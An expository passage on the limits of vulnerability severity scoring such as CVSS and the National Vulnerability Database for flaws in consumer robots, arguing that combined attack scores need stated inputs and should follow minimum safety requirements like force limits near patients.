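Severity bands alone can also be little help in deciding which flaws to fix first. IOActive, for example, lists 16 of the 38 flaws in consumer robots as critical and 14 as high. Missing information can raise a score too, because the National Vulnerability Database gives a flaw the worst possible score, 10, if the manufacturer announces it without any details. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) points out that different organisations may also score the same flaw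 differently.

The CVSS format partly addresses these objections. Each score comes with a short code that lists the inputs, so a reader who disagrees with an input can change it and recalculate. A single combined score for attacks on robots would also need to list its inputs, along with its weights and threat model. It would then be a reasonable tool for a particular decision, but still a poor way to decide which of two research attacks is better.

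Even when choosing a robot to buy, buyers should apply minimum requirements before using a combined score. A hospital could first reject any robot that an attack can make exceed its force limit near a patient, whatever the robot's other strengths, then rank the rest by weighted score.
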